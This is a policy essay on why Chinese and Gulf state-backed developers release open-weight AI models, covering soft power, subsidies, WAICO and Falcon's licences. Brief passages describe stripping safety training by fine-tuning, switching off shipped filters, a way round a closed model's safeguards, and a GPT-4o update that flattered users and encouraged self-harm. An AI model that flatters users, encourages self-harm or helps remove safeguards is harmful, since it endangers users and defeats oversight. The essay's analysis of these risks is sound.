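# Free Open-Weight AI Models as a State Strategy for Influence, and What It Means for Safeguards

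## What releasing a model's weights gives away, and the question this raises

An open-weight artificial intelligence (AI) model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Most leading Chinese developers release their models this way for free, as do several developers funded by Gulf governments. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Analysts disagree about why developers give away such an expensive product. Many see the releases as a way for states to win users, goodwill and a say in technical standards. Others think the firms are doing ordinary business in a market where they cannot yet charge for closed models. The disagreement matters for safety because nobody can take weights back after a release, so any protection the model carries depends on the developer being willing to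 build it in beforehand.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with input text to produce the next piece of output. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over trillions of words until the output becomes useful. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's July 2026 release notice, carried in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Most of what the developer pays for ends up in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

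The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Other people get hosted access, which means the model runs on the provider's computers and they use it through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send it requests. ChatGPT is a familiar example. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online. In a fully open-source release, the developer also publishes the training data and code, so that someone else could in principle repeat the training.

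People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, Luong (2026) notes that most of the models the paper describes as "open" are only open-weight. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licence terms and were released without their training code. BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, was released with data and code but still has limits on use. Models therefore differ in how open they are, but publishing the weights makes most of the difference to who controls a model, since that step alone lets outsiders run the model and change it.

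A modified version of a model is called a derivative. Someone might make one by training the model further on new examples (fine-tuning) or by compressing it to run on a cheaper machine. Luong reports that, as of March 2026, the Qwen models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models.

### What the developer gives up

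The most obvious loss is revenue. A closed model runs only on the developer's own service or a licensed host's, so the developer can charge for every request. After an open release, any company with enough computers can sell access to the same model, and anyone who can run it privately can do so without paying the developer. In return, the model can spread further. Krywko (2026) writes in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that letting outsiders host Kimi K3 could spread it far beyond what Moonshot's own computing capacity would allow. The developer can still sell a hosted service, but it has to compete with other hosts of the same model. It can also reserve some rights in a licence. Moonshot's notice allows free use inside a company or inside a product and refers other uses to the licence terms. But a licence only helps against violators the developer can find, and they are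 harder to find after a release.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses sight of what users do with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that after release, developers cannot watch how people deploy the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. This account carries some weight because the framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself. A company that hosts its own model can check who its customers are, look for suspicious requests and close accounts, though it sees only the requests and has a narrow view of what customers do with the answers.

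A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer see how the model is used, and it also loses its deployment safeguards, the protections that work only while the provider runs the model. These include filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and account bans. A provider can also add a hidden mark to everything the model generates so that others can recognise it as machine-made, but a person running a downloaded copy can leave that step out. Developers can ship a filter along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute agrees, but still thinks such tools are worth releasing because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give honest companies something to build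 into their products.

Finally, a developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to repair or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but copies remain on private machines. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

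A more drastic case came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, and that the weaknesses this had exposed were minor. Access returned from 1 July, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026). No government could have enforced such an order against a model that people had already downloaded. That loss of control worries safety researchers, but it may also be part of what attracts customers to open weights. A bank or ministry outside the United States that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a foreign government's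 decision, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running.

All of this runs in one direction. A developer can open a closed model at any time and can never close an open one.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Built-in safeguards are part of the model's weights, so every copy includes them. Deployment safeguards are part of the provider's own software and procedures, which users don't download. Tse and colleagues at one point name safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. That is slightly too narrow, because their own framework also recommends filtering hazardous material out of the training data, and anything dangerous that a model never learned is also missing from every copy.

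Built-in safeguards survive the download, but users can still remove them. Tse and colleagues report that an attacker can undo safety training with a small number of harmful training examples, and can get the safety-trained model to write them. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens the safeguards unintentionally. Would-be misusers don't each need the skill to do this, because one competent team can strip the safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. From here on, a robust safeguard means a built-in safeguard that still works after a determined user has tried to remove it by further training. Such safeguards are difficult to build, so a developer's reasons for trying deserve attention.

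They deserve more attention because open-weight models are capable. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. The gap can be smaller on some dangerous skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's August 2025 tests of gpt-oss-120b, which covered practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models of the time scored about the same.

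### What a state might get in return

A developer that gives up revenue, or its government, may gain soft power in return. Joseph Nye, the American political scientist who introduced the term in 1990, meant by it the ability to get what one wants from others through attraction rather than force or payment. *Whatever happened to soft power?* (Nye, 2022) gives the example of the Summit for Democracy that President Biden held in December 2021, which representatives of more than 100 countries attended. China, which was not invited, used broadcasts and social media to argue that it had a different and more stable kind of democracy. Both governments were trying to win admiration for their own systems.

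Adoption simply means that people or organisations start using a technology. The Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face are evidence of adoption, since somebody chose to build each one on Qwen.

Standards influence is the ability to shape the technical rules that others follow, and it can be formal or de facto. Formal influence comes through standards bodies. For example, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish a joint standard on assessing risks, and a national delegation that gets its preferred wording into such a standard influences everyone who follows it. De facto influence comes from others adopting a technical practice without a standards body being involved. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model with a "mixture-of-experts" design, which saves computation by using only the most relevant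 part of the weights at each step. DeepSeek did not invent the design, but Luong credits R1 with making large versions of it popular among open models, and it is now standard in leading models generally.

A state can make one of these gains without the others. A company that picks Qwen because it is free has adopted it, but its managers may think no better of China afterwards, and may replace it next year with a model that is cheaper to run. A free product also doesn't fit neatly within Nye's definition of soft power, because a gift that saves the recipient money is much like payment. Download counts therefore can't show whether a state has gained influence. China is not the only country hoping for such influence. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, find that the American and Chinese governments' AI action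 plans both call for open models, and they regard such models as increasingly important to both countries' soft power.

### The market-discipline claim

The worry about free models rests on the claim that customers will pay only for AI that behaves, and that a developer that depends on revenue therefore has to make its models safe. Insurers, investors and courts add to this pressure, and the combined effect can be called market discipline. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's positioning as the safety-first company has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than those of competitors. This is evidence that a reputation for safety sells, but it is harder to tell how much actual safety the buyers are paying for.

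The *International AI Safety Report* supports a moderate version. It says that reputational, legal and commercial constraints give frontier companies an incentive to deploy their models safely, and that thieves who stole a model would face none of these constraints. It also says that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. One reason is that customers pay for a model that serves them, and someone who wants help writing fraudulent emails is better served by a model that complies. The victims of the fraud are not the developer's customers, so their losses reach the developer only through lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity.

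A bolder version of this argument hardly relies on customers. The essay *Want to win the AGI race?* argues that alignment, the ability to make a system reliably do what its makers intend, could be what limits the deployment of sufficiently advanced AI. If so, a developer that cared only about winning would still have to invest in safety. That would apply to a government seeking influence as much as to a company seeking profit. But the argument concerns systems that their makers would be afraid to run, so it has little bearing on a model that works well for its maker and that a stranger later retrains for fraud.

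Releasing a model's weights weakens market discipline on the developer, even if its motives are purely commercial. The developer cannot see the misuse, many users never pay it anything, and it is unclear who should answer for harm when someone else has modified the model. Openness alone could therefore lead to a poor safety record, so such a record among open-weight developers would not by itself show that seeking influence makes developers careless.

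### Two questions and three kinds of developer

Is the motive for these releases non-commercial? A motive is commercial if the developer or its sponsor hopes to gain revenue, now or later, and non-commercial if the aim is influence, prestige or national capacity. A company that gives a model away today to sell cloud services around it next year has a commercial motive, even if its government approves of the release.

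How would a non-commercial motive affect safeguards? The developer might have less reason to invest in them, since no paying customer demands them. It might have more, since a public disaster would spoil the goodwill the release was meant to earn. Or the change of motive might make little difference. This matters more than it would in a regulated industry because the decision is still largely up to developers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which surveyed practice in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

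The answers to both questions depend on the organisation, because "state-backed" covers organisations with quite different sources of funding. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are private firms that the Chinese state encourages. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that government support has played a substantial role in Chinese open-weight development but is not the sole cause of its success. It also finds that the firms are trying various ways to turn adoption into income, with uncertain prospects. Luong's paper puts more emphasis on the state's role, but still leaves open whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of advanced chips under American export controls.

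A non-commercial motive for releasing weights is easiest to believe in for state-backed laboratories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are government-backed research organisations that do not depend on selling a model to keep operating. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is state-funded in a country with a small home market and ample public money. A non-commercial motive is much harder to establish for Alibaba, which has shareholders and sells the cloud computing on which many of its users run Qwen.

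## The view that China's open releases are state strategy

Alibaba's shareholders and cloud business don't rule out a state motive, because the Chinese government could encourage a profitable company to release models in order to gain influence abroad or build national capacity. National capacity here means being able to develop and use AI at home without depending on foreign suppliers. There is good evidence that Beijing wants both and sees open release as a way to get them. It has endorsed open-source AI in successive plans since 2017, it subsidises the industry that makes the models, and its officials present the models to developing countries as a public good. It is much harder to show that any of this explains why a particular company released a particular model.

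### Open source in the plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, made open source one of four basic principles in its AI development plan of July 2017. *Full Translation* (2017), the English version published by Stanford's DigiChina project, translates the principle as "Open-Source and Open". Under this principle, the Council called for companies, universities and research institutes to share their innovations, for civilian and military researchers to exchange results, and for China to take part in AI research worldwide. The large language models that companies now release did not yet exist. Luong notes that Chinese firms at the time were imitating Google's and Facebook's free AI software libraries. Baidu, for instance, launched Apollo, an open project for developing self-driving vehicles.

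The state's interest in open source is older than the plan. In the early 2000s the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a government-funded operating system intended to replace Microsoft Windows. Luong traces a continuous policy from then to the present, aimed at encouraging innovation at home and relying less on American proprietary software. Building domestic capacity in this way would make sense even if nobody outside China used the results.

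Luong finds the same emphasis on open development in the 14th Five-Year Plan, which the government adopted in 2021. The most specific commitments came in August 2025, when the State Council issued its Opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, a policy for spreading AI through the whole economy. Georgetown University's CSET translated the document as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). In Clause 11, which covers open source at home, the Council promises to support open-source communities, gather models, tools and data sets in the open, and set up ways of assessing and rewarding contributions. It encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' course credit and to recognise it when assessing staff achievements. It also wants China to produce "internationally influential open-source projects".

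Clause 6 covers cooperation abroad. The Council describes AI as an "international public good", calls for open-source, accessible AI technologies, and promises to help countries in the Global South, roughly the developing world, build their own AI. The second half covers closer coordination on governance rules and technical standards. Free technology, help for poorer countries and influence over the rules make up most of the strategy that outside analysts attribute to Beijing, and all three appear in this one clause of a cabinet document.

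Global cooperation is only one of six fields in the Opinions, however, alongside science, industry, consumption, people's welfare and government. The main numerical targets are also domestic: a penetration rate for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A government that mainly wanted its own factories and offices to use AI would also want plenty of free models.

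According to Luong, the draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, keeps the support for open source and also calls for using practical applications to improve models. In the government's 2026 work report, Premier Li Qiang said that Chinese large models were leading the global open-source ecosystem and promised to support open-source communities (*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*).

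### Subsidies and state data

Beijing puts a lot of money into the AI industry, but little of it seems to be reserved for open models. For example, Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as 50%, although data centres in those regions were running at only 20–30% of capacity. A company that kept its weights secret could use the same cheap power.

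The government also helps customers pay for API access to models and for licences to use trained models. Luong attributes this partly to Chinese consumers' reluctance to pay for software. Such subsidies may help an open-weight developer that sells a hosted service, but licence subsidies are most useful to developers that charge for licences.

According to Luong, the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have all invested "millions" in developing open-source AI. That amount could pay for communities, tools and smaller models, but not for many frontier models. The AI Plus Opinions promise further support, including fiscal support, government procurement and "patient capital" (investment that can wait many years for a return), but don't give amounts.

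State data sets are perhaps the clearest case of a public body giving away something developers need. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, has published FlagData, a large open collection in several languages and media. In March 2025 the government set up a national platform for registering public data. It has also let companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, under accounting standards issued in 2023, to encourage them to collect and organise it. All of this could help both open and closed developers.

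Luong observes that open releases rose rapidly alongside state support. According to the research group Epoch AI, the cumulative number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. The Chinese total grew much faster in proportion, but American developers added more models, 409 to China's 305, without a comparable state programme. The rise in China also began about five years after open source became national policy, and just after ChatGPT had shown developers everywhere what a language model could do. State support may have helped, but these figures are weak evidence that it was the main cause.

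The Chinese government's count is much higher. In July 2025 the State Council Information Office said China had released 1,509 open models, more than any other country. Such totals depend heavily on whether they include modified versions of other people's models. The claim is more useful as evidence of motive, since announcing the ranking suggests that the government sees open models as a source of national prestige.

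### The offer to developing countries

Chinese officials connect open models with foreign policy most directly when they address poorer countries. Li Qiang stressed open-source development at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he also announced a Chinese-led body for AI cooperation, as Dawn reported in *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. A year later, officials took the message to the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) quotes Yu Xiaohui, president of a government think tank, telling a China-hosted panel that open source "is good for all countries and all groups and all people". Officials from Russia, Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives joined the session, and speakers repeatedly complained that the benefits of AI could end up in a few rich countries. Semafor's reporter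 saw an implicit contrast with American models, which can be expensive and restricted. The pitch was well timed, since Washington had cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only the month before.

Xi Jinping opened that year's conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, ten days after the panel. In *Full text*, Xi (2026) urged his audience to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and said China would always provide "international public goods relating to AI". He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, a modest offer of about 1,000 places a year for the entire developing world. He also announced AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and said China would enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system.

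Xi's speech is weaker evidence on models than it first appears. Alex He points out in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* that neither the speech nor the statements around it explicitly committed China to open-source models. Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry, went further at the same meeting and said China would provide the world with high-performance open-source large models, according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Most such models belong to private companies. Ke may have been confident that the companies would keep releasing them on their own, or he may have thought the government could ensure that they did.

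The institutional part of the offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more followed on 30 and 31 July, among them Viet Nam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, and WAICO by then had 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*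 (2026).

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) places all 29 of WAICO's original members in the Global South, a label that fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia poorly. Alex He's description of the members as exclusively non-Western fits better. WAICO's connection with open models is looser than some accounts suggest. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, lists promoting open-source collaboration among the agreement's purposes, but Xinhua's summary of its aims mentions only cooperation, governance and beneficial, safe and fair AI.

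Free models may matter to WAICO in a less formal way. Chatham House argues that China's attempt to lead on AI governance would gain little support without impressive models that people around the world already use. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai conference, sees WAICO as a way to get developing countries to use China's "stack", meaning its models and the technology around them. She calls the popularity of Chinese open-source tools a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency". But she notes that China's earlier efforts to found technology-governance organisations have had little success, and says she won't be convinced by this one until a broader range of countries joins. The signatures at the end of July increased the number of members more than their variety.

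The official aim is in tension with the one Schaefer describes. In October 2026 China published a progress report on its programme for building AI capacity abroad. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the report called for more openness and open source, with access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*, 2026). A country that reached that goal would need China less. Downloadable weights could serve either aim. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines depends less on its supplier, but may still look to China for the next version.

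### How free models might become influence

In his June 2025 essay *China's AI Gambit*, Liu Shaoshan, who heads a robotics and AI research centre in Shenzhen, set out a theory of how free technology turns into power. The essay begins with TCP/IP, the rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet. The US government had paid for the early research, which produced the ARPANET network in 1969. In March 1982 the Department of Defense made TCP/IP the standard for military communications and required every computer on ARPANET to adopt it by 1 January 1983 or lose its connection.

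The government also made the change easy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid BBN, Stanford, Berkeley and others to write TCP/IP software for the main kinds of computer. The code then went into a public release of the Unix operating system, so researchers could use the network without writing their own software. An academic network funded from 1986 spread the rules through American universities. American engineers held leading positions in the groups that maintained the rules, which gave the United States a say in how the internet developed long after other countries had adopted it.

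Liu turns this history into advice using Everett Rogers's 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, which sorts people by how readily they adopt something new. The most adventurous users want the best technology, so China first needs models about as good as OpenAI's. The next group wants to try things out in real applications, and free code and documentation let foreign developers do that. The larger, more cautious group after them wants compatibility with what everyone else uses, so China has to get its interfaces, file formats and tests into international standards. Liu expects the most reluctant users to adopt the technology last, through Chinese engineers who work abroad and take part in standards bodies.

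He concedes that China is poorly placed for the standards step. An American organisation runs the secretariat of the main international committee on AI standards, and Chinese experts led only one of its five working groups. He proposes bypassing the committee through what he calls "code-as-standard". Chinese companies would build their preferred technical rules into free software and products for emerging markets, and the rules would become normal because people were already using them. In the previous section's terms, he wants de facto influence to make up for China's limited formal influence.

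The comparison with TCP/IP is weakest here. Two computers can exchange data only if they follow the same rules, so every organisation that adopted TCP/IP gave others a reason to adopt it. A bank, by contrast, gains little from using the same language model as its suppliers, and its engineers can often replace one model with another by changing a modest amount of software. A bank that has fine-tuned Qwen and built tools around it would still have to redo part of that work. Zweifel-Keegan goes further, arguing that adopting Chinese models ties a country to architecture and hardware requirements that China dictates. But the same weights can usually run on American chips, and Beijing has no equivalent of the Pentagon's deadline, since it cannot disconnect foreign developers who choose other models.

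Liu's essay is also a proposal, not an account of what the government was doing. He asked for a state fund to support Chinese participation in technical governance and for a "Chinese Hugging Face" because he thought China lacked them. He also has a stake in the proposal, since he works on AIRSHIP, one of the open-source projects he recommends as a vehicle for Chinese standards. The AI Plus Opinions, issued two months after the essay, also call for influential open-source projects, but their clause on open source does not mention the fund he proposed. The essay shows that someone well placed in Chinese industry sees free technology as a means to power, but it does not show that officials adopted his reasoning.

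Other Chinese scholars give reasons for openness that have little to do with foreign users. Luong cites Wang Zhe of Beihang University and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who argue that open-source models let developers explore different technical paths, share what they have learned more easily and spread the cost of development. Those would be good reasons for a country with several capable companies and not enough advanced chips to favour openness, even if it brought no influence.

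### The two loops

Luong's *Two Loops* builds on this second line of thought. In the first loop, models improve through use. A company releases a model, others adapt it and publish the results, and the next developers start from a better position. In late 2025, for example, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small one for describing videos, which ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had made by fine-tuning an Alibaba model. DeepSeek similarly used a Qwen model as the base for a smaller version of R1, which it says can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. Neither company had to pay to repeat the most expensive stage of training, a saving that matters more to developers short of chips.

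The second loop operates in factories. A manufacturer adapts a small open model to a particular job, such as spotting faults on a production line, and the work generates data that nobody could collect from the internet. Developers use the data to improve the model, the factory finds more uses for it, and each new use yields more data. Luong cites a factory in Guangdong where AI and high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Because small models need far less computing power than frontier ones, American restrictions on advanced chips do little to slow this loop.

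The first loop is easy to observe, but its benefits are not confined to China, since an American start-up can download the same improved models as a company in Hangzhou. The second loop could favour China more, because China has so many factories, but a downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer. Alibaba learns from a factory that runs Qwen only if the factory chooses to share its data. Luong reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, described China's high-quality data in April 2025 as "fragmented and scattered", and that Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data. Letting companies count data as an asset may encourage them to collect more of it, but also to keep it to themselves. Factories could produce the same data using a cheap closed model. The second loop therefore explains why Beijing wants inexpensive AI in its factories better than it explains why the weights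 should be public.

Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or was driven to it, and describes the government's thinking as a mix of both: China was a latecomer short of computing power, and it wanted its industries to adopt AI widely without depending on foreign products. Open source became a principle of AI policy in 2017, while the broad American controls on advanced chips began in October 2022, so the controls cannot have created the policy. They may well have made it more attractive, and Zweifel-Keegan suggests one possible reason. China does not have enough computing power to run models for the whole world, but if it gives away the weights, other countries run the models on their own machines at their own expense. Those countries could then see the releases as generous even if China made them because of a shortage at home.

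### Support is not direction

The main weakness of the state-strategy view is that government support for open source does not show that the government caused or directed any given release. The State Council addressed the AI Plus Opinions to provincial governments and ministries, and in the clause on open source it promised support and encouragement but did not require any company to publish its weights. The 2017 plan listed both "Market-Dominant" and "Open-Source and Open" as basic principles, and under "Market-Dominant" the Council left the choice of technology to companies. In Liu's own example, the Pentagon ordered the move to TCP/IP and paid for the software, so the American government clearly caused it. Nothing comparable in these texts connects the Chinese government to DeepSeek's decision to release R1 or Moonshot's to release Kimi K3.

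American policy is a useful check on the inference. The US government endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and OpenAI released two open-weight models the following month, but few people would conclude that the government had directed the release. Luong attributes it to competition from DeepSeek. The two cases are not equivalent, because the Chinese government has more power over its companies than the American government does, but showing that it directed a release still requires evidence that it used that power to influence the decision.

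The timing doesn't establish the connection either. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 around the opening of the Shanghai conference, and DigiChina's introduction to its forum calls the release "seemingly coordinated". It may have been, but a company with a new model to advertise would choose the country's biggest AI event without any prompting, particularly in a year when Xi was speaking. Alex He, who accepts that open models serve Beijing's interests, concludes that official initiatives alone don't explain the releases, and thinks openness will last only as long as the companies find it useful.

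The state could also influence companies without giving written orders. Samm Sacks of New America, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes officials at the conference using careful language to signal broad policy, which companies then interpret and may benefit from following. A developer that hopes for subsidies, government customers or an easier relationship with regulators could decide to release a model without being asked. The lack of an order is therefore only weak evidence against state influence. A better test would be a case where policy and profit conflicted, such as a company that kept releasing its best models after it could have earned much more by keeping them closed.

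The government may also influence releases by allowing them. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.AI) whether foreign users should be able to download their weights. If officials can stop a release and choose not to, they have at least accepted it, and they may welcome the goodwill it brings. The company's own reasons for releasing the model could still be entirely commercial.

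## Why Gulf governments pay for models they give away

With Alibaba or Moonshot, it is hard to separate the company's commercial reasons for a release from the government's political ones. Any non-commercial motives should be easier to see in the Gulf, where a government usually pays for the model and a public institute or state university often builds it.

Gulf officials often justify their models in terms of sovereignty, by which they mean much the same thing as national capacity. That is a good reason to pay for a model but a weaker reason to give it away, since a government could keep the weights private and still run the model in its own ministries. Licences are a good place to look for other reasons for the release, because they set out what the developer wants in return.

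### What Falcon's licences ask for

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023. Its first licence for the model (TII, 2023) required anyone who expected to earn revenue from it to apply for permission. TII would then take 10% of the revenue above $1 million a year, unless it set a different rate. At the 10% rate, a company that earned $3 million in a year from a Falcon product would have owed $200,000. The licence counted any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative, so these terms covered those models too.

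The same licence also required any public statement about a derivative to say that it was "built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute", and TII could make reasonable requests about how prominent the credit was. The government also stressed reputation. In *Technology Innovation Institute launches open source Falcon 40B*, the Abu Dhabi Media Office linked the release to TII's "growing international influence". It also described the model as open source for commercial use, even though the licence included a royalty.

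On 31 May, TII dropped the royalty it had introduced earlier that month and moved Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, modify and sell the work without paying. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributes the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and adds that free access strengthens the UAE's position as a global AI leader. Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed TII's AI unit, said the institute was "committed to using technology to unify humanity".

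TII's decision to drop the royalty comes close to what the Chinese evidence lacked, a case where a developer had to choose between revenue and reach and chose reach. But TII gave up very little. Under the old terms, licensees first had to report their revenue a year after getting permission, so none could have owed anything yet. A private company might have dropped the royalty just as quickly if customers refused to accept it.

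TII still kept some control. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, a model more than four times as large, and restricted who could sell hosted access to it. Anyone who wanted to offer shared copies of the model through an API needed a separate agreement and was not covered by the licence's promise of royalty-free use (TII 2024). Other businesses were largely unaffected. According to TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company could build a paid product on Falcon 180B and rent machines to run its own copy. A cloud provider could rent out those machines, but it could not sell direct access to a copy that many customers shared.

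This restriction looks commercial, because selling hosted access is one of the main ways to earn money from an open-weight model. It may have served Amazon's interests more than TII's own. *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), by the European think tank Open Future, reports that TII trained the model on Amazon's cloud and that Amazon offered it to customers, apparently without having to follow the hosting rule. Open Future thinks the rule may have protected this partnership, although its terms were not public. TII's parent council also launched its own AI company, AI71, that November, according to Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?*. Abu Dhabi may therefore have had a business interest in who hosted Falcon.

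The restriction on hosting did not last. The licences for Falcon 2 (May 2024) and Falcon Mamba (August 2024) and the general Falcon licence of December 2024 have no hosting clause and require no royalty. TII tried charging for commercial use, then restricting hosting, and abandoned both. But every licence it has written for these models requires users to name the institute. The December version drops the name Falcon from the required credit, which now says that a derivative "is built using artificial intelligence technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". These terms are what one would expect from a developer that cares more about recognition than revenue.

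Since Falcon 180B, the licences have also included an acceptable use policy. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 has four short rules against breaking the law, harming minors or other living beings, spreading falsehoods to hurt people, and harassment. These rules are only licence terms, so someone who ignores them still has a working model.

TII keeps more control over the service it runs itself. The November 2025 terms of its Falcon mobile app forbid users to resell the app or use it to build a competing service. They also let TII use what users type to improve its models, subject to their privacy settings. The free weights may therefore help TII by advertising an app that brings in data.

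### The $300 million foundation

In February 2024, TII launched the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit meant to fund open-source generative AI, beginning with Falcon, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. TII committed $300 million as a founding member. In TII's *UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Launches ‘Falcon Foundation’* (2024), Faisal Al Bannai, the research council's secretary general, said such initiatives help steer AI "towards greater transparency and accessibility". TII also said the foundation would reduce dependence on outside vendors and help the UAE "leapfrog into a technology-driven future".

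The Falcon Foundation's initial money came from the institute that makes Falcon. Middle East AI News compared the foundation to the Linux Foundation, which supports the free operating system that runs much of the internet. That comparison is generous to Falcon, because much of the Linux Foundation's money comes from companies that already rely on open-source software.

Still, $300 million is a large sum by the standards of public support for open AI. The investments Luong found by the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou were only in the "millions". But a single leading model can cost $300 million to develop, and TII gave no timetable for spending the money, so the announcement is better evidence of the reputation Abu Dhabi wanted than of its actual spending.

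### K2 and the case for publishing everything

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, gives away much more than weights. Its K2 series began in 2024 with K2-65B, which MBZUAI calls the world's first fully reproducible open-source foundation model, meaning outsiders had what they needed to repeat the training. In September 2025, the university and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, released K2 Think, a model designed to reason step by step.

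The UAE government presented K2 Think as a national achievement. The president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, announced the model about a week in advance in *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifas contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025). The announcement was timed for the birthday of his late predecessor. The model was less home-grown than this suggested, because the team had built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

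MBZUAI then trained its own base model, which *K2-V2* (2025) describes as built from scratch. In January 2026 it used this model as the basis for K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI (2026) called "a major milestone for the UAE’s technological sovereignty". The European Open Source AI Index lists public links for the model's data, weights and training code. This openness supports the claim to sovereignty in a way secrecy could not, because outsiders can examine how the developers made the model and check that it doesn't depend on someone else's weights.

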